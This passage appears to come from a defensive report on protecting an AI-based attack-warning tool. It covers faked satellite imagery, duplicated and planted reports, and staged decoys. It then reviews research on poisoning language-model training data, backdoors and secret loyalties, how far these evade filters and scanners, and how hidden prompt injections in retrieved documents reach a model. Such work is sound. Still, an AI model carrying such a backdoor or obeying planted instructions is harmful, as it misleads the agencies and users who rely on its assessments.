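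The base in Bahrain really had been hit, and DW's *Fact check* (2026) notes that genuine images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed the damage. An agency should therefore treat a fake as if it had never arrived. If it lowered the estimated chance of an attack because one picture of it was false, a rival could take advantage by circulating crude fakes of its own real troop movements.

Making fakes has also become easier. On 30 July 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that let users choose a place and type what they wanted to see there. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists used it to make an image with a false Russian missile silo beside a real one. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) describes how its reporters generated a picture of Iran's oil terminal at Kharg Island on fire. Google withdrew the feature the next day.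 The federation doubts that doctored commercial pictures would fool another country's military intelligence, which has its own satellites. A warning tool that relies on public material is more exposed to such fakes.

Software that detects synthetic images takes little computing power to run on every picture, but it is often wrong. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 published methods on 2.6 million images without retraining them. The best method was right 75% of the time on average, and the worst 37.5%. The detectors averaged only 18–30% accuracy on pictures from three recent commercial generators, so they classified most of these fakes as real.

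*RSFAKE-1M* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on satellite images rather than general ones, using half a million fakes from ten AI models and half a million real images. Existing detectors scored between 50% and 61%, when guessing would score 50%. One had scored 100% on the older collection of fakes it was trained on, but scored 53% here. When the researchers trained detectors on images from one of the ten models, the detectors recognised that model's images almost perfectly but often did little better than chance on another's. This makes detectors less useful against a state, which can build a private model whose images no detector has been trained on.

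Most of the images in that collection are also entirely synthetic, whereas many fakes from recent conflicts are genuine pictures with a small area changed. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) offers a test set for finding local edits, but it contains only 60 images, half of them authentic.

Detectors are still useful for deciding which pictures an analyst should look at first, but their results shouldn't count as evidence that an image is genuine. Nor should a missing watermark. Finding SynthID shows that Google's AI made or edited at least part of a picture, but if it's absent, the forger may simply have used another company's model. Fact-checkers exposed several of the war's fakes with more traditional methods, by finding the original picture or noticing nonsensical coordinates or several plumes of smoke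 in nearly identical stages.

### Tracing copies to a common origin

A planted story becomes more dangerous when other sites repeat it. Software can find the copies by comparing wording, matching photographs and following the links and sources each article cites. It then groups articles with a common origin so that the tool counts each group only once.

Counting copies of one report as independent reports can greatly inflate the estimated chance of an attack. Suppose the chance of an attack in the coming month is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each report of a field hospital is three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by 3 for each independent report. Reports are independent in this sense if, once we know whether an attack is coming, one report doesn't make another more likely. Five independent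 reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, which raises them to 243 to 99, a chance of about 71%. If all five are copies of one report, the odds rise only to 3 to 99, a chance of about 2.9%.

| Separate origins among the five reports | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |

A mistake about a single origin can therefore decide whether the tool issues an alert. If a rival asks a language model to rewrite its story in twelve styles, a program that compares wording may count twelve origins. It may also merge two genuine reports into one if two residents see the same convoy and describe it in similar terms. An analyst who reads the language can often catch these mistakes, but that takes time.

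News-based event datasets make copying harder to see. Software or human coders turn articles into rows that record who did what to whom, where and when, which a warning tool can process much more easily than prose. However, the dataset may record ten articles from one source as several events if they give slightly different places or dates, and it may record an anniversary article about an old battle as a new battle. GDELT, a large public dataset that software compiles from news around the world, records how many articles mentioned each event. That number measures attention, and a rival with many websites can raise it.

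An agency that uses such a dataset should ask for the article behind each row and do its own grouping. It can also compare an automated dataset with one that human coders check. The human-checked dataset will usually arrive later, so the comparison is better for finding gradual manipulation than for catching a false report the same day. The comparison also fails if both datasets draw on the same news agencies.

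Even perfect tracing can't identify every common origin. One official may show the same hospital tents to five reporters at the border, who then write separate stories. Their articles share no text or photographs, but all of them rely on the same deception. An analyst should ask how each reporter learned about the hospital and whether anyone arranged the visit.

### Comparing different kinds of sensor

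Someone who can invent a news story may be unable to fake satellite, radar and ground-sensor data that match it. For the field hospital, an ordinary satellite photograph could show tents, a thermal image could show whether anyone was heating them, and radar could show vehicles at night or through cloud. A road-traffic feed might show ambulances arriving.

This kind of check exposed a fake image in January 2026. After militants attacked the airport at Niamey, the capital of Niger, a picture circulated that seemed to show the terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor had photographed the airport the same day. Its staff found that the picture showed a different airport and that AI had added the smoke and flames.

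Comparison can also show that an adversary's pictures are genuine. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how Washington Post reporters tested satellite images that Iran had released of damage to US bases. They laid the images over the latest available high-resolution pictures from Planet Labs and lower-resolution ones from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme. The Iranian images appeared authentic. In older Planet images, the reporters also found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's release didn't show. A set of authentic images can therefore still give analysts an incomplete picture of events.

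The reporters had to work this way because they could no longer rely on their usual check, satellite images. Planet began delaying its images of the region in March 2026. On 4 April, it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely at the US government's request (Shakil, 2026, for Reuters). The stated purpose was to stop adversaries using the images for attacks. According to CJR, Washington also temporarily cut off Ukraine's access in 2025 to commercial images that the US government had bought.

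The border tool in the earlier example uses images bought from one company, so a foreign government could remove its only independent check during a crisis. Contracts with companies in different countries reduce this risk. Airbus, a French supplier, charges in the low hundreds of dollars for an image, according to CJR. That is affordable for checking one hospital but expensive for watching a whole border every day. Free Copernicus images cover wide areas, but their resolution is too low to identify many vehicles. The agency also has to make sure two suppliers aren't reselling pictures from the same satellite.

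Ground sensors need the same scrutiny. In April 2026, France's weather service filed a complaint about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. Gamblers had twice won bets on unexpected temperature spikes, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that technicians examined the data and inspected the station before the service went to the police.

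If someone did heat that sensor, a signature on its readings would still have been valid, because the sensor would have measured the warm air correctly. Comparing its readings with those from nearby stations is a better test. Someone could deceive the border tool in a similar way by driving one heavy lorry back and forth past a vibration sensor. A second sensor further along the road would show whether a convoy had travelled along it.

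Sensors can disagree even when nobody has tampered with them. For example, a satellite may miss a field hospital because it passed before the tents went up or because trees hid them. An agency therefore needs to record when and under what conditions each sensor could have seen the hospital. If clouds blocked the view, the agency should treat the photograph as providing no information, not as evidence that the hospital is absent.

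### Rating sources and holding back doubtful items

Many NATO militaries grade intelligence with a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the report's credibility. Separate grades help because a reliable source can pass on a false story. F means that nobody can yet judge the source, so a new local account belongs there rather than in E, which is for sources with a bad record.

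A report is weaker evidence of an attack if a rival could have planted it. Suppose a report has a 60% chance of appearing before an attack and a 20% chance when no attack is coming, which gives the ratio of 3 used above. Then suppose a rival plants a report in 30% of the cases where none would otherwise have appeared. The chance of seeing a report rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 before an attack and to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 without one. The ratio falls to about 1.64, so one report raises the chance of attack from 1% to only about 1.6%.

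The possibility that some reports are planted weakens all of them, including the true ones, even if the agency doesn't know which are false. Screening restores some of the lost value. If the earlier checks caught two-thirds of the planted reports and rejected no genuine ones, the ratio would recover to about 2.3. In practice they will reject some genuine reports, and the section on testing covers how to measure this.

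Suppression has the opposite effect. In the original example, there is no report 40% of the time before an attack and 80% of the time otherwise, so the absence of a report halves the odds of an attack. If the rival can suppress half of the genuine reports before an attack, there is no report 70% of the time before an attack, and the absence of one lowers the chance of attack only from 1% to about 0.9%. An agency that knows the neighbour has silenced local media should stop treating a lack of reports as reassuring.

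The 30% is an assumption, and nobody outside the rival's government knows the true figure. Analysts can try several values and see whether the decision changes. They should also set the figure separately for each source and subject, because a provincial news site may report accurately on floods and football for years but publish whatever the army wants about troop movements.

A rival can build a source's record of accuracy on purpose. It could feed an account two years of accurate but harmless news before using it for one lie. A rating based on past accuracy would be highest just before the deception. It is better to ask what the source could have seen, who controls it and what it has published that the rival would have preferred to hide.

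A rating is no use if the agency attaches it to the wrong source. In February 2026 an account using the name of MizarVision, a Chinese satellite-intelligence company, posted a colour picture of a ship burning at an Iranian naval base. It closely resembled an image Vantor released that day, taken by a satellite that produces only black-and-white pictures. A Vantor director concluded that someone had coloured it with AI. SpaceNews attributed the post to MizarVision, but an impostor more likely made it, because DW found that the company publishes only on two Chinese platforms and has disowned any X accounts that use its name.

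Some items will remain doubtful after every check. The agency can keep them out of the main score, show them to an analyst and calculate a second score that includes them. Suppose the border tool gives 0.35 from checked material alone and 0.58 with ten unverified reports added. If a rule instead let unverified material add at most 0.1 to the main score, that score would be 0.45, below the alert threshold of 0.5. The tool would still send the ten reports to an analyst because of the gap between 0.35 and 0.58. The limit would meet the requirement about twenty false accounts, as long as the software recognises the accounts as unverified.

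Holding items back is seriously risky, because the first evidence of a surprise attack may well come from people the agency does not know. A rival could silence the established media and then rely on the agency's caution to delay everyone else's reports. It could also post hundreds of obvious fakes so that the genuine video sits in a long queue. The agency can reduce both risks by giving each item a deadline, say two hours, after which an unread report goes to a supervisor. Reviewing one item from each origin before reading the copies also shortens the queue. The agency should never delete a doubtful item, since a later report may confirm it.

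The text in the queue can also contain hostile instructions for a language model, so a person or a separate, restricted program should review it.

### Activity that is real but staged

Crosby and Brenning list six things that a user must be able to trust about an image: its time, location, orientation, view, origin and content. Their signing device covers most of these, but it can't guarantee the view, meaning that the scene is unstaged, because a satellite operator never controls what is on the ground. If the neighbour puts up an empty field hospital, the satellite's picture of it will still be authentic, with a valid signature and a correct supplier's record.

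Comparing data from different sensors can expose a cheap decoy. During the war with Iran, pictures circulated that supposedly showed an air strike on the painted outline of an aircraft. Chopra reports that AI had generated one of them, and Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found no Iranian confirmation of the story. The trick would still be possible, because paint can look like an aircraft from above. But a painted outline casts no shadow and doesn't reflect radar as an aircraft does.

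Better decoys, such as equipment on sale in China, imitate heat, radar reflections and movement. Watching a site for longer makes it more expensive to fake convincingly. For example, a working hospital needs water, fuel, staff and regular deliveries, and it produces rubbish. A rival can fake these too, but doing so takes much of the work of building a real hospital.

An army can hide preparations for an attack behind real exercises, without using decoys. Before October 1973, Egypt repeatedly massed troops and held exercises near the Suez Canal, across from Israeli-held Sinai. Israel responded to one build-up that spring with a costly partial mobilisation, but no attack came. On 1 October, Egypt began another large exercise as cover for its final preparations and announced that it was sending some reservists home. Israeli military intelligence still considered war unlikely on 5 October, the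 day before Egypt and Syria attacked.

The troops, bridging equipment and artillery that Israeli observers saw were all real. Accurate reports of them would have passed every check described so far. The observers misjudged what the troops were for, a mistake the earlier exercises had encouraged.

Repeated exercises also make a build-up weaker evidence of an attack, and verification can't fix this. Suppose a build-up comes before 90% of attacks and occurs in 10% of ordinary months. Seeing one raises the chance of attack from 1% to about 8%. If the rival holds so many exercises that build-ups occur in 60% of ordinary months, seeing one raises the chance to only about 1.5%. A tool trained on data from those months would correctly give build-ups less weight, but the rival would have held the exercises to produce that result.

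To meet the earlier requirement on repeated exercises, the tool could give separate scores for what the neighbour could do and what it probably intends. Repeating an exercise doesn't reduce the neighbour's ability to attack, so the ability score shouldn't fall. But that score will be high during every exercise, and a government can't mobilise each time. It could take smaller steps, such as cancelling leave or moving a satellite to watch the area more often.

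The estimate of intentions should focus on what differs from previous occasions. On 4 October 1973, the families of Soviet advisers began leaving Egypt and Syria in a hurry. This hadn't happened during earlier military exercises, and Israeli analysts struggled to explain it.

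## Vetting training data and models obtained from others

Checking incoming reports is not enough to protect a warning tool, because how it interprets them depends on what it learned earlier, mostly from data and models that other people made. Suppose the tool on the contested border combines a licensed language model, which a company trained on text from the public web, with a small scoring model, which the agency trained on records of past crises. A rival could have tampered with the training data for either model years before it planned an attack.

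### What poisoned data does to a model

A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. During training, software gives the model an example, compares the model's output with the desired output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. This procedure doesn't check whether an example is true, so false examples change the parameters just as true ones do.

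The effect of false training examples depends on how they differ from the genuine ones. If an attacker mislabels past crises at random, the model becomes less accurate about everything. If the attacker records real attacks as accidents, the model learns to score every border clash too low. To create a backdoor, the attacker adds alarming reports that contain an odd phrase and labels them "calm". Because the rest of the data still links troop movements with danger, the model learns to score reports as calm when they contain the phrase and scores other reports normally.

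Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider lost accuracy and political bias fairly easy to detect because both show up consistently in tests. Both are harder to detect in a warning tool. An evaluator can ask a chatbot about a disputed island a hundred times and see which side it favours, but can't check a warning tool's risk score for a quiet border this way because nobody knows the correct score. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, in which a capable model would work for the attacker's interests in many situations without a fixed trigger. They doubt that current models can do this independently, but think models may soon be able to.

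### How many documents it takes

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged the field's earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. If that were true, large models would be hard to poison, because they learn from so much text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models learned from about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, learned from half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained some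 normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, because this behaviour is harmless and easy to measure.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. That number also mattered most in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

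The figure of 250 does not hold in every case. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity also depends on how far training has progressed. Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is much simpler to produce than the fluent, plausible but wrong assessment a rival would need from a warning tool to hide an attack. Their study also left open whether such backdoors survive post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into a useful assistant.

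Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that backdoors planted in pretraining can survive later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain three small models, then used three stages of clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. On standard tests after the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

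That trigger was ordinary text that would naturally appear on the victim's computer. A rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to plant, worked on only 10.5% of prompts. For a warning tool, the equivalent would be the name of a border province. A rival wouldn't need to plant anything in the tool's input on the day of the attack, because genuine reports would contain the name.

The 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues still saw some successes at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly and colleagues' total. So a small amount of poisoned data can produce a more complex behaviour, but not reliably.

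Subtler behaviour can need far more data than a backdoor that gives a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved normally. This took about 60,000 training conversations and worked in roughly 70% of suitable test cases, whereas a fixed-phrase backdoor took fewer than 900 examples in the same type of model. Such a loyalty is therefore hard to plant through stray web pages, but a supplier or an insider could add the conversations directly.

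### Ways into the training data

Before these experiments, in 2023, a team led by Nicholas Carlini argued that poisoning web-scale datasets was already practical. The team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, according to Souly and colleagues. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training dataset. Most documents come from general web crawls, and many of the crawled sites let outsiders add content.

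Even so, Wikipedia alone might be enough. An attacker who altered 6.5% of 0.067% of the documents would change about 44 in every million, or 44,000 in a dataset of a billion. Getting the altered documents past the developer's filters would be harder. Banerjee and Aarne call pre-training poisoning a "spray and pray" operation because an outsider can't control which documents the developer keeps or what the model learns from them.

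In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules. The researcher did this alone, without access to the company's systems.

The grid for the border tool listed a backdoor in the licensed model as a high-cost supplier attack. The backdoor should now also appear in the public-information column at a lower cost. A likelihood of 1 is still reasonable there, because the neighbour would have to guess years in advance which model the agency would buy.

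### Fixed copies, signatures and supplier records

Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can change its contents after the list is released. The agency should therefore download the data once, hash every file and train only on that copy. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using write-once storage, rechecking the hashes regularly and ensuring that no one can change a dataset alone. They also recommend logging every later filter or transformation, so that investigators can trace any poisoning they discover afterwards.

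If a file already contained 250 poisoned documents when the agency calculated its hash, checking the hash later would not reveal them. A fixed copy is still useful because the agency can remove the documents if it later finds them, then retrain from a known starting point.

Model files need similar protection against an attacker replacing the genuine parameters with a poisoned version. The developer can sign each release, and the agency can check the signature on delivery and regularly compare the running model's hash with the approved one. During training the parameters change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare, and Banerjee and Aarne consider this an open research problem. A signature also can't reveal poisoning that happened before the developer signed.

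Supplier records are meant to cover this earlier period. For each model, the agency needs to know which older model it was built on, where the training data came from, who could change the data and which other AI models generated any of it. The last point matters because AI-generated text can pass on hidden traits of the model that generated it, even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. Suppliers may refuse to disclose all this, and contract terms can only partly solve that problem. Data companies also don't yet have a good way to prove that their records are true.

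### Filtering the data

Some poisoned examples are obvious once somebody looks, and a single confirmed one is enough to start an investigation. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, an AI monitor read random samples of 100 training conversations and rated how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When 3.1% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was.

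Filters have to be extremely accurate to protect a large language model. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents. An attacker who needs 250 to survive has to plant 250,000, which is only about 0.0003% of the text for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If the filter catches 99%, 25,000 documents are enough. These figures assume the filter never discards genuine text, which is unrealistic.

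The agency's own data are easier to vet. Suppose it has 50,000 records of past crises, of which 250 are poisoned, and its filter catches 99% of the poisoned records but also flags 2% of the genuine ones. Reviewers would need a few weeks to read the roughly 1,240 flagged records, and the filter would miss two or three poisoned ones. The agency can also plant known bad records to check that nobody has sabotaged the filter.

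These figures depend on poisoned records looking suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned data that survived 11 defences, including one that had another model paraphrase every example. Even defenders who knew exactly how the data had been poisoned couldn't filter out the poison. The researchers also used the method to plant password-triggered behaviour. An adaptive attacker who can add enough data to a fine-tuning set can therefore get past today's filters, and the researchers recommend examining the finished model as well.

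### Scanning finished models

The largest government effort to vet AI models was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It began in 2020 with detecting backdoors, which it called trojans, and expanded in 2022 to include repairing models. University and company teams submitted detectors, and evaluators tested them on clean and backdoored models that the teams hadn't seen.

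*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods of detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it needs similar models for comparison and becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It was arguably the most successful method, but it takes a lot of computing power, and the number of possible trigger phrases for a language model is enormous.

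Detectors for one type of AI often failed on another, and many were sensitive to details of how the evaluators had trained the models. They also raised false alarms because clean models develop "natural" trojans from misleading patterns in their data, such as cows usually appearing on grass. A warning tool could acquire a natural trojan too. If every build-up described as an "exercise" in its training data ended peacefully, the model might learn to treat the word as a sign of safety. A rival could exploit this by announcing an exercise, without having poisoned the data or the model.

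In a late round of the contest, the top four teams' detectors perfectly separated language models with backdoors from clean ones. The evaluators then tried the detectors on 12 models whose backdoors were weaker, working less than 95% of the time. Some detectors did much worse, and the worst did no better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference. A rival might accept a less reliable backdoor if it was harder to find, since the rival could place the trigger in dozens of reports when it mattered.

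Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are a "security crisis" and that they have too many possible inputs for traditional detection to be feasible. TrojAI gave evaluators a way to measure backdoor detection and showed that a detector's good score can easily be misleading, but it didn't cover AI agents or models above about 7 billion parameters.

Scanners for backdoors have improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a Microsoft scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. If an agency thought a model had a 5% chance of containing a fixed-output backdoor, a clean scan would reduce that to about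 0.6%. A clean scan would be much weaker evidence against a backdoor whose trigger depended on context or whose designer had prepared for the scanner.

### Looking inside the model

Another method examines a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing an input. In the TrojAI study, researchers recorded activations for inputs that set off a backdoor and for ordinary inputs, then averaged each group. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, and a simple test called a linear probe measured how far a new input's activations lay along it. Given one triggered and one ordinary input chosen at random, the typical probe ranked the triggered one higher about 99% of the time.

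Building the probe required knowing the trigger, which an agency usually won't know. The summary that describes Microsoft's scanner also cites an experiment in which probes reached similar accuracy without that knowledge. However, researchers had planted the behaviour in the models used in that experiment, and it is unclear how well the result applies to a backdoor that a state designed to resist probing.

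*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a way to search for a backdoor's unknown trigger. In one test, the trigger was a special marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. These phrases would still give an investigator a strong clue where ordinary questioning of the model might find nothing.

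*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a harmless backdoor that made models switch languages. Researchers broke the models' activations down into simpler patterns, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Suppressing those patterns didn't necessarily stop the switching, because one part of the model detected the trigger and another controlled the response. An agency might therefore be able to detect a backdoor that it can't yet disable.

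All these methods need access to the model's parameters. If the agency can only send questions to a supplier's server, it has to judge the model by its answers, which is called black-box testing. Lamerton and Roger's testers detected the hidden loyalty this way only when they knew which politician it favoured, and their best technique then succeeded in 17% of attempts. Knowing what activated the loyalty was not enough.

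*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is more positive about black-box tools. The researchers built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to generate varied questions. However, some of the planted behaviours were overt, whereas the loyalty Lamerton and Roger studied appeared only under narrow conditions. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model.

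Unlike Lamerton and Roger's least-informed testers, an intelligence agency already knows from its threat assessment which countries would likely benefit from a manipulated tool. It can give the tool the same reports with the countries' names swapped and see whether the scores change. Some differences will be legitimate because the countries have different histories. The test could also miss a loyalty that appears only before an attack.

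### Retraining a suspect model

Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived all three stages of clean post-training. Cutting out the parts of a model that seem responsible can help in tests, as can training the model to resist disturbances in its activations. But Reese and colleagues describe complete removal without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

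*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also set off the backdoors it tested. This gives a scanner more chances to detect a backdoor, but blocking one trigger phrase may not make the model safe.

The surest remedy is to train a new model from scratch on a copy of the data with the poisoned examples removed. The agency could do this for its small scoring model in hours or days. A large language model would cost far too much to retrain, so the agency would have to switch to another supplier.

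### Open-weight models from rival countries

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Open-weight models appeal to intelligence agencies because an agency can run them on a closed network, check their hashes and inspect their activations, none of which it can do with a model that exists only on a foreign company's servers. But running a model on a closed network doesn't remove a backdoor, and a model has far too many parameters for anyone to read them as they would read computer code.

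*SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor that made an open-weight agent leak data when the system date was in 2026. A buyer who tested the model in 2025 would have seen nothing unusual. Cleaning the input wouldn't help a buyer who didn't know the trigger, because every computer has a date. An agency can at least test a model with the clock set to various future dates, although a rival could choose another ordinary trigger.

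Published government evaluations mostly address other questions. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Their downloads had nevertheless grown by more than 1,000% since January of that year, according to CAISI's figure in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

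CAISI (2026) later judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was significantly weaker at hacking tasks than the newest leading models. These findings help a buyer compare abilities, but they don't show whether a model contains a backdoor. CAISI is also part of the US government, which has an interest in how Chinese products compare with American ones.

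There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has planted a backdoor for its government in an open-weight model. But the state could compel or infiltrate a developer, and the agency probably couldn't detect the result. A government outside the American alliance has similar reasons to worry about American models. For a warning tool aimed at a particular rival, it is sensible to avoid that rival's models in any role that can lower a score.

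Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using the models to check one another's outputs. This protects against one compromised developer. It helps less against poisoned data on the public web, because all the developers may have collected the same pages.

### A defence with a mathematical guarantee

The methods so far all depend on recognising poison. Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the damage poison can do even if nobody finds it. The agency uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of several separate slices, then trains one model on each slice. All the models judge each new case, and the agency takes the most popular answer. Adding or removing an example changes only one slice, so it can change at most one vote.

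Suppose there are 101 models, of which 70 vote "stable" and 31 vote "unstable". Each vote that switches from "stable" to "unstable" reduces the lead of 39 by two. After 19 switches the vote is 51 to 50 and the answer is still "stable", but after 20 it could be 50 to 51. Adding or removing up to 19 training examples therefore cannot change the answer. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the guarantee covers only nine alterations.

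This is far short of the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Even if all 101 models agreed, the guarantee would cover only 50 changes. To cover 250, the agency would need a lead of at least 500 votes, which would take about 1,300 models if the votes split in the same proportions.

The guarantee, however, assumes the worst case, in which every poisoned example changes a vote. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents weren't enough to backdoor a single model. If each of the 101 models needed 250, an attacker would have to get about 5,000 into the right 20 slices. If the hash used a secret key, the attacker couldn't choose the slices and would need about 25,000 documents scattered at random. These estimates are rough because the experiments involved a different type of model, and unlike the figure of 19, they aren't proven.

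This approach lowers accuracy because each model learns from a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on three image collections. The last column shows how many additions or removals the system could withstand and still be guaranteed to label half of the test images correctly.

| Images | Slices | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
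| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Animals and vehicles (50,000) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles (50,000) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Animals and vehicles (50,000) | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

More slices gave a stronger guarantee for an easy task such as reading digits, but a weaker one for the harder tasks, because the models became so inaccurate that they disagreed with one another. Crisis forecasting is harder still, and wars are rare. If the agency divides records that include 60 past attacks among 101 slices, at least 41 models will be trained on no examples of an attack.

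Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, suggest estimating how many models the data can support by dividing the number of available examples by the number one model needs to learn the task. If the agency has 50,000 records and a useful model needs 5,000, it can support about ten models, which can't guarantee protection against more than five changes to the training data. Computing time is a smaller problem. With 16 narrower models, Wang and Feizi cut total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9, although processing the test images took up to eight times as long.

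Later methods improve the trade-off somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by reusing each example in several overlapping slices. Further gains may be limited, because partition voting already comes within a constant factor of an unproven limit on what any defence could achieve, proposed in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022).

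Agencies with few records would normally start from a pre-trained model, which has already learned general patterns from other data. But if all 101 models start from the same one, poison in its training data can change all 101 votes. The guarantee then covers only the records that the agency divided into slices. With 50 slices, Levine and Feizi's variant with shared learning raised accuracy on the animals and vehicles from 70.2% to 90.9%, but its guarantee is also limited, since it covers only changed labels and assumes that the images themselves are clean.

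The agency could avoid the shared model by training small models from scratch on numerical records, such as daily counts of troop trains, flights and field hospitals. It would still have to check how those counts were made, because if one language model had extracted them all from news reports, a backdoor in that model could affect every slice.

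## Keeping planted documents from steering a language model

A rival can mislead a language model that has no backdoor by planting documents for it to read. The model may accept a false statement in a document as fact, or it may follow an instruction hidden there (prompt injection). These problems need different defences because a false news story may contain no instructions, and a hidden instruction can work even if nobody would believe the rest of the page.

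### How a planted document reaches the model

Suppose an analyst asks the border tool whether the neighbour has prepared to treat casualties near the rail junction. Software has already split every collected article into passages of a few hundred words. For each passage, it has calculated an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It now calculates an embedding for the question and picks the closest passages, perhaps five out of 200,000. It pastes these into a prompt with the question and the agency's instructions, and the model writes an answer. If the model runs an agent, it may also generate a request to use a tool, such as search or email.

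False content enters when the software collects the article, but it affects the model's answer only if the passage ranks among the closest five. A hidden instruction arrives the same way, but it can also change how the model treats the other four passages and which tools the model uses. Its author can write it in white text on a white background, for example, so an analyst who opens the page may not notice it. Markers in the prompt can show where a document begins and ends, but they can't force the model to ignore instructions between them.

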